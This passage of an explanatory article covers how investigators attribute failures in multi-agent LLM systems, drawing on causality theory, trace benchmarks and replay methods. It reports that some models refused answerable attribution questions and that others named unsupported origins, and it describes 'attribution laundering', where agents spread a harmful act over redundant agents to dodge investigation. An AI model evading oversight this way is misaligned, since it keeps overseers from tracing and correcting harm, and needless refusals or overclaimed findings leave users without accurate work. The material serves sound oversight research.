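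The study ran three systems on public test tasks. Captain-Agent assembles a new team of agents for each task, and Magentic-One has a coordinator that directs a fixed team. SWE-Agent is a single agent that repairs code, so its components are functions such as planning and using tools. A program placed between the agents and the language model copied every request and reply. Of the 380 runs, 220 failed: 85 from Captain-Agent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent.

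Three experienced developers labelled the failures, then settled their differences by discussion. Before that, their Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. They disagreed about a fair number of steps even though they had the complete trace.

The main automated judge was GPT-4o with tools for looking up individual steps. Given the full traces and the correct answer to each task, it identified the right component in 65.9 per cent of runs and the right step in 30.3 per cent. Without the correct answer, the figures fell to 59.1 and 26.1 per cent. Chen and colleagues then withheld parts of the trace. Metadata here means the task, the agents' instructions and tools, and the system's design and code.

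| What the judge could read | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The paper reports that full traces raise step accuracy from 17 to 30 per cent, a relative gain of 76 per cent. Missing inputs do less damage when the judge is looking for the right component, because that is easier to guess from the agents' roles. To find the step, the judge has to know whether an agent misused good information or correctly used bad information, and the outputs may look the same in both cases.

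Early mistakes were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One, the judge's step accuracy was 52 per cent when the decisive step fell in the last third of the run, 19 per cent in the middle third and 8 per cent in the first third. But the decisive steps in Magentic-One and SWE-Agent were concentrated near the start.

Re-running part of the task helped only a little. For up to three suspected steps, the judge predicted what a correct step would have produced. It then replayed the run, changed the step's input to steer the agent away from the error, and examined the next three steps. Step accuracy rose from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent, about six more runs out of 220, and component accuracy from 65.9 to 66.7 per cent. Chen and colleagues did not continue the replays to the end because they had found that wider problems in the system's design make many tasks fail even after a correction. If no single correction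 would make a run succeed, the definition based on correction doesn't identify a decisive step.

Models newer than GPT-4o did no better on these traces. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) gave 218 of the traces to five newer models, which found the right step in 10 to 24 per cent of cases. Zhu and Pu had cut the middle out of any request longer than 3,000 characters, which may have removed some of the evidence. When they redacted the content of every step and kept only the structure, all five models scored zero.

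### Which fields reveal the origin

Most of Zhu and Pu's paper concerns their own benchmark, also called TelemetrySuffBench, in which they planted each fault and so knew its origin. In every run, a group of components must update one particular ticket, document or order and then verify the result. A registry lists short labels and the records they stand for.

In a faulty run, one component chooses a valid label for the wrong record. This causes no problem until several steps later, when another component looks the label up in the registry and the system updates the wrong record without an error message. A final check then finds the mismatch. This resembles the wrong refund, where the agent chose order B at some unrecorded moment and the payment went through normally.

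The benchmark has 96 runs without faults and 216 with them. The faulty runs come in 108 pairs. The two runs in a pair have the same task and the same outcome, but a different component introduced the wrong label. There are nine kinds of component, including planning, memory and retrieval, and each is the origin equally often. Zhu and Pu sorted the information in the traces into seven kinds of field:

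| Kind of field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Identity | Which component acted, and what type of event it was |
| Decision | The label that the component chose |
| Provenance | The registry of labels, and any retrieved documents |
| Propagation | Which events led to or depended on which |
| Tools and state | Inputs, tool results and changes to memory |
| Verification | The expected record and the actual one |
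| Final status | Success, failure and error messages |

With the full trace, all five models detected nearly every failure. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found the exact origin in 97 per cent of the faulty runs, GPT-5.5 in 90 per cent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 85 per cent. Qwen 3.7 Max found it in only 34 per cent, so a trace can contain enough information for one model to find the origin but not for another.

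Zhu and Pu then reduced each trace to metadata, keeping only the type and status of each event, the links between events, and the names and arguments of tools. Detection stayed almost perfect, with F1 scores of at least 99.5 per cent, but no model found the origin in more than 0.5 per cent of cases. About 98 per cent of answers blamed a symptom, the update to the wrong record. Two other reduced versions, based on general fields from OpenTelemetry and from a related standard, OpenInference, gave much the same result. A company that uses OpenTelemetry could do better by also recording the optional text of prompts and replies.

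Next, they removed one kind of field at a time. Without the decision fields, origin accuracy fell to zero for all five models. Without the provenance fields, it fell to between 9 and 66 per cent. But removing the tool and state fields left it at 81 to 100 per cent, and four of the five models did at least as well as they had with the full trace. With only the identity, decision, provenance and verification fields, accuracy was 86 to 100 per cent.

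The benchmark's design explains part of the fall to zero. Once the decision fields are gone, the two runs in each pair look identical, so no method could get both right. Random guessing would still have found some origins, but the models scored zero because they nearly always chose the later step that looked up the label. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy also fell from 92 per cent to zero in a small test with a different planted fault, in which one component accepted evidence it should have questioned.

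The shop's original log has the same weakness, because it doesn't record which order number the agent chose or where that number came from. When Zhu and Pu kept only the fields for tools, verification and final status, every model's origin accuracy was zero.

### When the log cannot determine the origin

The hardest case for attribution is two observationally equivalent runs, meaning runs with the same log, that have different origins. If L(a) and L(b) are everything an investigator can read about runs a and b, then

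L(a) = L(b), but origin(a) ≠ origin(b).

Suppose two runs produce identical logs. In one, the planner chose the wrong label, and in the other, the memory component did, but the logs don't record which component chose it. Any method that names a single origin, and always gives the same answer for the same log, must be wrong about at least one of the runs. If the two cases are equally common, no method can identify the origin from the log alone more than half the time on average.

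The investigator therefore cannot determine the origin from this log. The same obstacle makes some hidden faults undiagnosable, as described earlier. An investigator with good priors can still say that the planner is the more probable origin, as long as they report this as a probability and not as a finding.

Zhu and Pu tested whether models give this answer. For 72 of their pairs, they hid enough fields that the model received exactly the same text for both runs. Some of these traces were sparse, while others kept as many fields as possible. The instructions told the models to abstain if the evidence did not support a single origin.

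No model gave a valid answer naming a single origin on the sparse traces, and results on the rich traces varied widely. A second set of instructions told the models to rule out alternative origins before answering. The table also shows how often each model abstained on rich traces that contained enough information to answer.

| Model | Unsupported answers | With instructions to rule out alternatives | Needless abstentions, before and after |
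|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% → 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% → 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% → 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% → 0% |

The rich traces were more detailed but no more useful for identifying the origin, and the extra detail seems to have encouraged the models to answer. People could easily make the same mistake with a long log. The instructions to rule out alternatives helped three of the models, but GPT-5.6 Sol then refused to answer a third of the questions it could have answered. A company that wants to use a model for this work could first test it on pairs of identical logs to see whether it names an origin even when the evidence doesn't support one.

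These faults are synthetic, and nearly all of them work in the same way, so the scores of 97 per cent are weak evidence of accuracy on real incidents. For example, Duan and colleagues' program found the right step in 91 per cent of runs with planted faults in a large successor to Who&When, but in only 27 per cent of the natural failures in TraceElephant. Recorded content probably matters in real incidents too, because redacting it also reduced accuracy to zero on TraceElephant.

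Real traces may also leave out the origin, whereas TelemetrySuffBench always includes it among the events a model can choose from. Raj and colleagues note that many of the models they studied don't reveal their reasoning, so an error may begin there and become visible only later. In the refund case, if the stale-copy explanation is right, the fault began with a refresh that never happened, so choosing any step in the agent's trace would be wrong.

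## What a counterfactual must show to establish a cause

Both definitions of the decisive step depend on what would have happened if a step had gone differently. A log cannot contain such counterfactuals because it records only what happened. The simplest counterfactual test for a cause is the but-for test, which courts also use. Under this test, event A caused outcome B if B would not have happened but for A.

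The test is about causation in one particular case. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, calls this actual causality, to distinguish it from general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". Misleading documents may cause wrong refunds in general, even if no document contributed to the refund of order B.

If the stale-copy explanation is true, both of its events pass the test, since neither does harm alone. The test doesn't rank the two. Events that nobody would blame also pass, such as the instruction to refund order A, without which the agent would not have refunded anything.

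### When two sources name the wrong order

Suppose the memory store and a retrieved document both gave the number of order B, and the agent would have followed either one. Correcting only the store or only the document would still have left the agent refunding order B. Neither error passes the but-for test, though together they explain the refund. Philosophers call this overdetermination. On the shop's figures it would happen in only 2 runs in 10,000 (0.02 × 0.01), but it would be more common if somebody had copied the document's order numbers from the store.

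The answer changes if the store's wrong entry was marked "confirmed", so that the agent used it without opening the document. If the store had returned the correct entry, which had no such mark, the agent would have opened the document to check, found order B there and refunded B anyway. The store's error again fails the but-for test, but it clearly led to the refund. The document played no part because the agent never read it.

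In the standard example of pre-emption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if she hadn't thrown.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl published a definition of actual causality in 2001 that handles both cases, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. It describes a situation with variables, and with equations that give each variable's value in terms of the others. In the 2015 version, X is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

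- X and the outcome both happened.
- There is a set W of other variables (possibly empty) such that, if we change X and hold W at the values it actually had, the outcome does not happen.
- No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

For the pre-emption story, let M be 1 if the memory store returned order B, and D be 1 if the document names order B. S is 1 if the agent reads order B in the document, and R is 1 if the agent refunds order B. The equations are

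S = D and not M, and R = M or S.

| Test | M | D | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct the store | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct the store, hold S at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct the document | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Correcting the store alone doesn't prevent the refund. But the agent never actually read the document, so we may hold S at 0, and correcting the store then prevents the refund. The store's error is therefore a cause. The document isn't a cause, because changing it leaves M at 1 and the refund goes ahead whichever variables we hold fixed.

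In the overdetermined case, the agent read both sources, so the equation is R = M or D. Correcting only one source leaves R at 1, whatever else we hold fixed. Correcting both changes R to 0, so the pair is the cause, and Halpern calls each member "part of a cause".

Earlier versions of the definition also let an investigator set other variables to values they never had, so the store and the document each count as a full cause, because either would have been decisive if the other had been correct. This freedom led to odd results. In one example, a man loads a second man's gun, the second man doesn't shoot, and a third man shoots a prisoner dead. The 2001 version made the loading a cause of the death, because it allowed a scenario in which the second man shot and the third did not. The 2015 version rules that scenario out.

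Small changes in the facts can change whether something counts as a cause. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die.

| Amount that kills the fish | Cause under the 2015 definition |
|---|---|
| 120 kg | Each company |
| 80 kg | Company A only |
| 50 kg | The two together, but neither alone |

Halpern notes that at 80 kilograms the law would typically want to treat company B as a contributing cause too.

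Holding facts fixed can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there, and the victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival, although it only countered a danger it had created. Halpern proposes ignoring hypothetical situations that are less normal than what happened. Somebody then has to judge what is normal, which can be awkward. The test that identified the memory store also relied on an abnormal situation, in which the agent had an unconfirmed number and failed to check it.

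### How the choice of variables affects the verdict

If the shop left S out of its equations, the pre-emption story would look exactly like overdetermination. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) accepts that an event may be a cause in one model of a situation but not in another. He sees this as an advantage because people can then argue about which model describes the world better.

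Gössler, Sokolsky and Stefani (2017), in *Counterfactual Causality from First Principles?*, consider it a serious flaw. Their example is a lamp with three switches, each set to −1, 0 or 1. The lamp lights if at least two switches are in the same position, which is logically equivalent to some position having no switch in it.

Switch A is at 1, and switches B and C are at −1. Under the first description, A's position is not a cause of the lamp being on. The second description adds a variable for each position, recording whether it is empty. Position 1 was not empty, so we can hold that fact fixed while moving A to 0. No position then counts as empty and the lamp goes out, which makes A's position a cause. Gössler and colleagues argue that equivalent models should lead to the same conclusion about causes. Halpern replies that the two descriptions are different accounts of how the lamp works,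 so the conclusions should differ.

A log entry for each document the agent opened would resolve part of this for the shop, by showing whether S belongs in the model and what value it had. Gössler and colleagues recommend that safety-critical systems log everything needed to determine causes.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, grade causes by how close each one came to being decisive. They build on the 2001 definition. If an event is a cause, its degree of responsibility is

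1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that event. An event that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

If a candidate wins a vote 6–5, each of the six supporters was decisive and has a responsibility of 1. If the result is 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one supporter's vote became decisive, so each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6. In the overdetermined refund, the store and the document each have a responsibility of 1/2. These numbers are not shares of a total, since the six supporters in the close vote each have a responsibility of 1.

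The degree of blame also depends on what somebody knew, or should have known. Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, which is each marksman's expected responsibility given what he knew. Chockler and Halpern leave out intentions and the alternatives people had, so neither number is enough to determine who was morally at fault.

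*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments in which degrees of responsibility predicted people's judgements better than a simple counterfactual model did. But *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for investigating groups of AI agents, cites a newer study in which no formal measure consistently matched people's judgements.

### One run and the average run

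The tests so far assumed that the investigator knew every relevant fact. Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals, which gave *Abduct, Act, Predict* its name, allows for facts that the log leaves out:

1. Infer the unobserved conditions of this run from what happened.
2. Change one variable, overriding whatever would normally have set it.
3. Keep the inferred conditions the same and predict the outcome.

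Without the first step, the procedure estimates the change's average effect instead. Suppose the shop adds a misleading document to a random half of its test runs. The agent refunds the wrong order in 10 per cent of runs with the document and 4 per cent of runs without it. Removing the document therefore prevents an average of six wrong refunds in every hundred runs.

But the investigator is looking at a run that had the document and failed. It cannot be one of the 90 per cent of runs that succeed despite the document, and that changes the odds. The investigator needs to know how many of the ten failures per hundred would have been successes without the document. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study this quantity, the probability of necessity:

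PN = P(the run would have succeeded without the document, given that it had the document and failed).

The experiment doesn't measure PN directly, because each run either had the document or didn't. There are four kinds of run, and two very different mixtures of them fit the shop's results:

| Kind of run | Per 100 runs, if the document never prevents a failure | Per 100 runs, at the other extreme |
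|---|---|---|
| Fails either way | 4 | 0 |
| Fails only with the document | 6 | 10 |
| Fails only without the document | 0 | 4 |
| Succeeds either way | 90 | 86 |

In both columns, ten runs fail with the document and four fail without it. In the first, the document was necessary for six of the ten failures, and in the second for all ten. The probability of necessity is therefore somewhere between 0.6 and 1. With failure rates of p₁ with the document and p₀ without it, the general rule is

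max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁.

Tian and Pearl show that nobody can narrow this range without more data or stronger assumptions. If the document can never prevent a failure, the answer is exactly 0.6. That assumption could be false, because a strange document might sometimes prevent a failure by prompting the agent to ask a person for help.

When a condition more than doubles the failure rate, the lower bound on the probability that it was necessary for a given failure is above one half. Courts have often used this doubling as a test of legal responsibility because it means the condition was more likely than not necessary. A condition that raises the rate by a smaller factor may still have been necessary in most failures, because the rule gives only a lower bound.

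### What the bounds assume

The shop must have assigned the document at random, or in some way unrelated to the agent's chance of failing. If the document tends to turn up with confusing orders, some of the difference between 10 and 4 per cent may come from the orders. The failed run also has to resemble the test runs, with the same model and similar requests. The two percentages have to be accurate too. With only a hundred runs in each group, the difference between ten failures and four could be due to chance.

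A less obvious assumption is that each run has a definite outcome both with and without the document. Tian and Pearl consider this reasonable for devices with fixed but unknown characteristics, and less so for economies, where outside influences keep changing. A language model's random word choices must therefore be treated as part of the conditions that stay the same. If the log didn't save them, an investigator who re-runs the agent gets new ones.

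Ordinary records can sometimes supply information that an experiment lacks. In Tian and Pearl's invented lawsuit, a man chose to take a drug and died. In a randomized trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 without it. On its own, this result suggests a probability of necessity of only 12.5 per cent. Records of patients who chose for themselves show 2 deaths among 1,000 users and 28 among 1,000 non-users.

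According to the trial, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none of them had taken the drug. The 28 deaths among non-users account for all of these, so none of the users would have died without the drug. It was therefore necessary for both deaths among users, and the probability that it was necessary is 1. Tian and Pearl chose the numbers to illustrate the point. The shop could try the same method by combining its experiment with logs of ordinary runs, in which the agent chose which documents to retrieve.

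Recent work has made the bounds more useful. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, proved the best possible bounds for conditions and outcomes with any number of values, such as when a refund agent can pick any of several wrong orders. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even partial knowledge of which variables affect which can narrow the bounds.

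The probability of necessity (PN) is still a but-for measure. When the store and the document both name order B, neither is necessary for the outcome, although both are part of its cause. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that PN is too crude for processes with several stages, where the steps in between also matter.

### Blame from component traces

An investigator with one failed run and no experiment can still ask what would have happened if a component had behaved correctly. *A general framework for blaming in component-based systems*, by Gössler and Le Métayer (2015), shows how to answer this from a single trace. The method uses a specification of each component's correct behaviour to separate the failures that contributed to the outcome from those that made little or no difference.

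*Blaming in Component-Based Real-Time Systems* (Gössler and Aştefănoaei, 2014) gives an example with three processes that must take turns using a resource. Process 1 takes it at time 1, as it should. Process 2 must wait until time 3 but takes it at time 2, while process 1 is still using it. Process 3 must wait until time 7 but takes it at time 6, when no other process is using it. Processes 2 and 3 both broke their rules by taking the resource early, but only process 2 caused two processes to hold it at once.

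To confirm that process 2 caused the clash, an investigator might rewrite its trace so that it waits until time 3. But the resource's own trace would still contain an access at time 2, so the edited record would describe an impossible run. Gössler and Aştefănoaei therefore cut each trace back to the part that the fault could not have affected, then consider every correct way of continuing from there. Process 2 is to blame if all the continuations avoid the clash. Likewise, if a look-up agent reports the wrong order number and a payment agent uses it in a draft, the investigator has to replace both the look-up agent's message and the draft.

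The method is hard to apply to language models, because a specification such as "answer helpfully" allows far too many continuations. It also treats components as black boxes. *Programs as Actual Causes* (2015) points out that it therefore cannot construct histories in which a faulty component interacts with the others in ways not recorded in the log. Gössler and Aştefănoaei also assume that the system can fail only if some component breaks its specification. If staff were allowed to renumber the orders and the copy was refreshing on schedule, the method would find no cause for the stale copy.

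### Tracing failures through a causal graph

Large online services consist of many small programs, called microservices, whose operators constantly measure things like response times and error rates. When something breaks, hundreds of these measurements can change at once. CIRCA, short for Causal Inference-based Root Cause Analysis, looks for the one where the trouble started. It uses knowledge of the system's architecture to draw a graph of which measurements directly affect which. It then looks for a measurement whose relationship to its direct causes has changed:

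P(measurement | its direct causes) during the failure ≠ P(measurement | its direct causes) in normal running.

Suppose a slow database makes the order service slow, which makes the website slow. The website's response time is unusual, but expected given how slow the order service is. The order service's response time is likewise expected given how slow the database is. Nothing in the graph explains why the database is slow, so CIRCA would identify the database as the root cause.

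*Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) compared 15 causal methods and found CIRCA among the five that generally did best. CIRCA's results depended heavily on getting the start time of the failure right, especially in a large test system, and all the methods had difficulty with large systems. CIRCA also needs a graph and plenty of measurements from normal operation. The shop could draw a graph of its databases and services, but it would be much harder to draw one of how a language model uses each sentence it reads.

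A method of this kind can fail in Pearl's first step, because it infers the hidden conditions of a failure using a model fitted to normal data. *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis using In-Distribution Interventions* (2025) shows that the resulting error can grow with the difference between the failure and the normal data. It instead proposes estimating what would happen, on average, if the suspected component returned to normal, which the model can predict from data similar to what it was fitted to. This estimate is less specific to the incident but may be more accurate.

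### Harm spread over interchangeable agents

The but-for test is easy to defeat when several agents can do the same job. Sardianos and colleagues describe "attribution laundering", in which a harmful act is spread over redundant agents so that removing any one changes nothing. Agents might do this deliberately if they expected an investigation, but ordinary backup arrangements can have the same effect. Parts of a neural network can also stand in for one another.

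HANSARD's basic measure is the effect of removing a set S of agents:

v(S) = P(harm) − P(harm if the agents in S do nothing).

When one agent is removed, the remaining agents can react. Suppose the shop has three identical payment agents, and if one doesn't send a refund, another does. Agent 1 sends the wrong refund. Removing agent 1 has an effect of 0, because agent 2 or 3 would send it instead, while removing all three has an effect of 1.

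This is pre-emption again, and HANSARD handles it with Halpern's 2015 definition. Agents 2 and 3 did not send the refund, so the investigator may hold that fact fixed. Removing agent 1 then prevents the harm, so agent 1 is a cause. HANSARD also reports how many agents' inaction the investigator had to hold fixed, which is two here. It doesn't use Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), because k counts facts changed from what actually happened, and the 2015 definition doesn't allow such changes.

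A second number compares removing the whole group with removing its members one at a time:

ρ = (v(all agents) − the sum of v for each agent alone) / v(all agents).

| How the three agents work | Removing one | Removing all | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one can send the refund | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three must act in turn | 1 | 1 | −2 |

A value of ρ near 1 means no single agent was decisive and the harm came from the way they were combined. Spreading the act over more agents doesn't hide it, because ρ stays high. ρ also helps with overdetermination, where two agents both acted and holding other facts fixed doesn't make either one decisive.

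Sardianos and colleagues have designed HANSARD but not built it. They don't yet know what value of ρ should cause concern, or how ρ behaves when only some of the agents are interchangeable. A company that runs spare agents for reliability would get a high ρ for innocent reasons. Investigators would also have to estimate each v by re-running the system many times, which may be impossible if the provider has changed the model.

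Sardianos and colleagues require both counterfactual tests and a tamper-evident log with no undetected gaps in the channels it covers before an investigator claims causation. They also require matching records from an independent organization before the investigator names the company or person responsible. If a search that holds up to three agents fixed finds no cause, they say the investigator should report only that this search found none, because a larger search might find one.

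## Re-running an agent from an edited record

An investigator can sometimes test a counterfactual by restarting the agent partway through its trace with one thing changed. Resampling means restarting the agent many times from the same point, with or without edits, and counting the outcomes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should run such a test or use a method that such tests have validated. An investigator can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it by reading a finished transcript.

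### Replaying the refund step by step

Suppose the model provider still has the text that the refund agent received, which includes a document naming order B. The shop wants to know whether that document led the agent to choose B.

The shop first picks a restart point, ideally just after the agent retrieved the document and before it chose an order number. The agent might not retrieve the document if it restarts earlier, and it would probably repeat the wrong number if it restarts later, because that number would already be in the context.

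Next, the shop restores the system prompt, messages, tool descriptions and results that the model had at that point, and uses the same model version and settings. If the scaffolding had replaced older messages with a summary, the shop has to restore the summary instead of the originals.

The agent may call more tools after the restart, so the shop has to supply the results. They can come from the log, from a test copy of the shop's systems or from a program that makes up plausible replies. The shop shouldn't connect the agent to the real payment service, because the agent could send hundreds of real refunds.

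The shop then deletes only the sentence that names order B, because deleting the whole document would also remove everything else in it and shorten the context. As a further check, the shop could replace an irrelevant sentence of the same length, which should make no difference.

The shop now samples 200 continuations from the unedited record and 200 from the edited one, and grades them. A program can grade these by checking which order number the agent sends for payment. Other cases are harder to grade. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The original run failed because it never obtained the weather records. A re-run didn't obtain them either, but it gave an answer of 30 per cent, based on general historical patterns. The automatic grader accepted that, so anyone who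 looked only at the grade would have thought the fault was gone.

Finally, the shop compares the failure rates. Suppose the agent picks order B in 60 of the unedited samples (30 per cent) and 4 of the edited ones (2 per cent). In this context, the sentence raises the failure rate by 28 percentage points. By the bounds in the previous section, the sentence was necessary for at least 93 per cent (0.28 / 0.30) of the failures that occur with it present. The shop needs the unedited samples to know that 2 per cent is an improvement.

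The shop let the agent redo everything after the edit, but an investigator can also keep the later steps as they were. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) compares the two approaches for agents that answer questions through a series of searches. Keeping the later searches fixed tests whether repairing one result would change the answer by itself. Redoing them tests whether the agent would search differently after the repair. People usually mean the second test when they ask what would have happened.

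### Three ways to re-run an agent

| Method | Source of model outputs | Source of tool results | What the log must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | The log | The log | Every request and response, in order |
| Re-execution | The model, from the restart point | A restored copy of the environment | The context, model version and settings, and a snapshot of the environment |
| Simulated resampling | The model, from the restart point | A program or another model | The context, model version and settings, and examples of tool results to imitate |

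Exact replay doesn't run the model, so it can't show what the model would have done differently. It can test the code around the model, for example by checking whether the scaffolding drops the same error message again. NovaFabric, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder, has a mode that returns recorded results and ends with an error if the new run diverges from the record.

SymTrace, a tool by Luan and colleagues, combines exact replay with re-execution. It restarts a group of agents and answers their requests from the log until they reach the chosen point, then lets them run live. It checks that each new request matches the original, so it needs the full original request, including the messages, settings and tool descriptions. Many logs don't have this. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) could not replay the published Who&When failures in *DoVer* because the logs held only the agents' messages. They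 had to produce new failures and save a checkpoint at every step.

A snapshot may omit something that affects the re-run, even if the restored state matches the saved one exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored 24 states of a test environment in which tool calls failed at random, using a fixed script in place of a model. The restored states were identical to the saved ones, byte for byte, but the restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states at a 5 per cent failure rate and in 20 at a 20 per cent rate. The snapshot had omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls failed, and saving that position removed every difference.

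Five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with each other, so comparing them would not have revealed that they differed from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want investigators to report how closely an unedited replay matches the original. They found no such measurement reported for any of the earlier replay methods they reviewed. The differences never changed the final grade in their own test, but they didn't measure whether such differences would affect a real model's behaviour.

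### Why the same input can give different outputs

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Even at a temperature of 0, when the software always picks the most probable token, the output often varies between runs on the same input.

Rounding is one reason the same input can produce different text. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (10²⁰ + 1) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 1 is rounded away in the first addition. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions inside the model. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and all the text after it may differ.

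Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the team rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical.

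A customer can't make that change to a provider's system. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent repeated requests to a hosted model at temperature 1 with a fixed seed, which is supposed to make the random choices repeatable. None of the four calls they could compare gave the same output, while all 34 did on software they controlled. Four calls is a very small sample, and they couldn't tell which part of the hosted system caused the differences.

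Providers can also update a model without changing its name. If the shop ran its unedited samples in March and its edited ones in April, an update in between could look like an effect of the edit. Alternating between unedited and edited samples avoids this, but it doesn't help if the update came before the first sample.

An agent's re-run can diverge from the original because small differences add up over many steps and the outside world changes. Luan and colleagues re-ran 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems at temperature 0. A complete re-run reproduced the same failure 68 per cent of the time. Replaying the log up to the suspected step raised this to 81 per cent, even though most of the replayed portions were only two or three steps long. In one replay, Wikipedia rejected a request that it had answered in the original run.

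Successful runs were no more stable. When Luan and colleagues re-ran 54 of them three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed. The outcome of a single re-run after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit fixed or broke anything.

### How many samples a rare failure needs

If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is

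1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A behaviour that occurs in 1 per cent of samples has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples. It takes 299 samples to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

The same formula gives an upper limit on how often a behaviour occurs when none of n samples shows it. The 95 per cent upper limit is the rate p at which all n samples would be clean only 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/n when n is large.

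| Samples with no failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Suppose the wrong refund was the only one in 10,000 runs. The best estimate of the rate is 1 in 10,000, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. At the estimated rate, the shop would need about 30,000 full runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure again. If 100 runs all go well, the shop has learned almost nothing, because that would probably happen whether or not the fault was still there.

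Starting from the middle of the failed trace can help a great deal, because the unusual circumstances are already in place. An agent that picks the wrong order once in 10,000 runs may pick it 30 per cent of the time once it has retrieved the misleading document. *Before the Fall* uses this difference as a diagnostic. It compares

P(failure, starting after step k) with P(failure, starting from the beginning).

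The study applied this to 25 natural failures by small agents doing office tasks such as refunds and calendar changes. In 13, the run reached a point from which failure was more likely than at the start. Another 5 were failures of basic ability present from the start, and 7 were too unstable to classify.

Comparing two rates takes more samples than detecting one event. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between a 10 per cent failure rate and a 4 per cent one, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the shop would need about 280 samples per group. Detecting a drop from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent would take about 4,700 per group. These samples all come from one restart point in one trace, so the rates may be quite different for another customer's refund.

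### Keeping the original randomness

Resampling with new random numbers measures the average effect of an edit in this context. To find out how the edit would have changed the failed run, an investigator can follow Pearl's three steps for counterfactuals and reuse the random numbers that picked each token in that run.

The Gumbel-max method makes those random numbers explicit. For each possible token j, the software draws a random number gⱼ from a particular bell-shaped but lopsided distribution, named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel. It then picks the token with the highest value of

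log pⱼ + gⱼ,

where pⱼ is the model's probability for that token. This picks each token exactly as often as its probability requires. To generate a counterfactual, the investigator edits the context, which changes the probabilities, but keeps every gⱼ the same.

Suppose the agent chooses between A and B with the probabilities from the shop's experiment, and the random numbers in the failed run were 0.10 for A and 1.50 for B.

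| Order | Random number | Total with the sentence | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | log 0.70 + 0.10 = −0.26 | log 0.98 + 0.10 = 0.08 |
| B | 1.50 | log 0.30 + 1.50 = 0.30 | log 0.02 + 1.50 = −2.41 |

With the sentence in the record, B has the higher total and the agent refunds the wrong order. Removing the sentence while keeping the same random draws gives A the higher total, so the sentence changed the agent's choice in this run.

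Logs rarely contain the random numbers, but the investigator can draw sets of them that are consistent with the tokens the model produced. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel et al., 2025) shows how to do this for whole passages. In the two-order example, the model would still select B without the sentence in about 7 per cent of the sets that fit the failed run (0.02 / 0.30). Sampling with new random numbers gives B only 2 per cent of the time, because it ignores the evidence that this run's random numbers favoured B.

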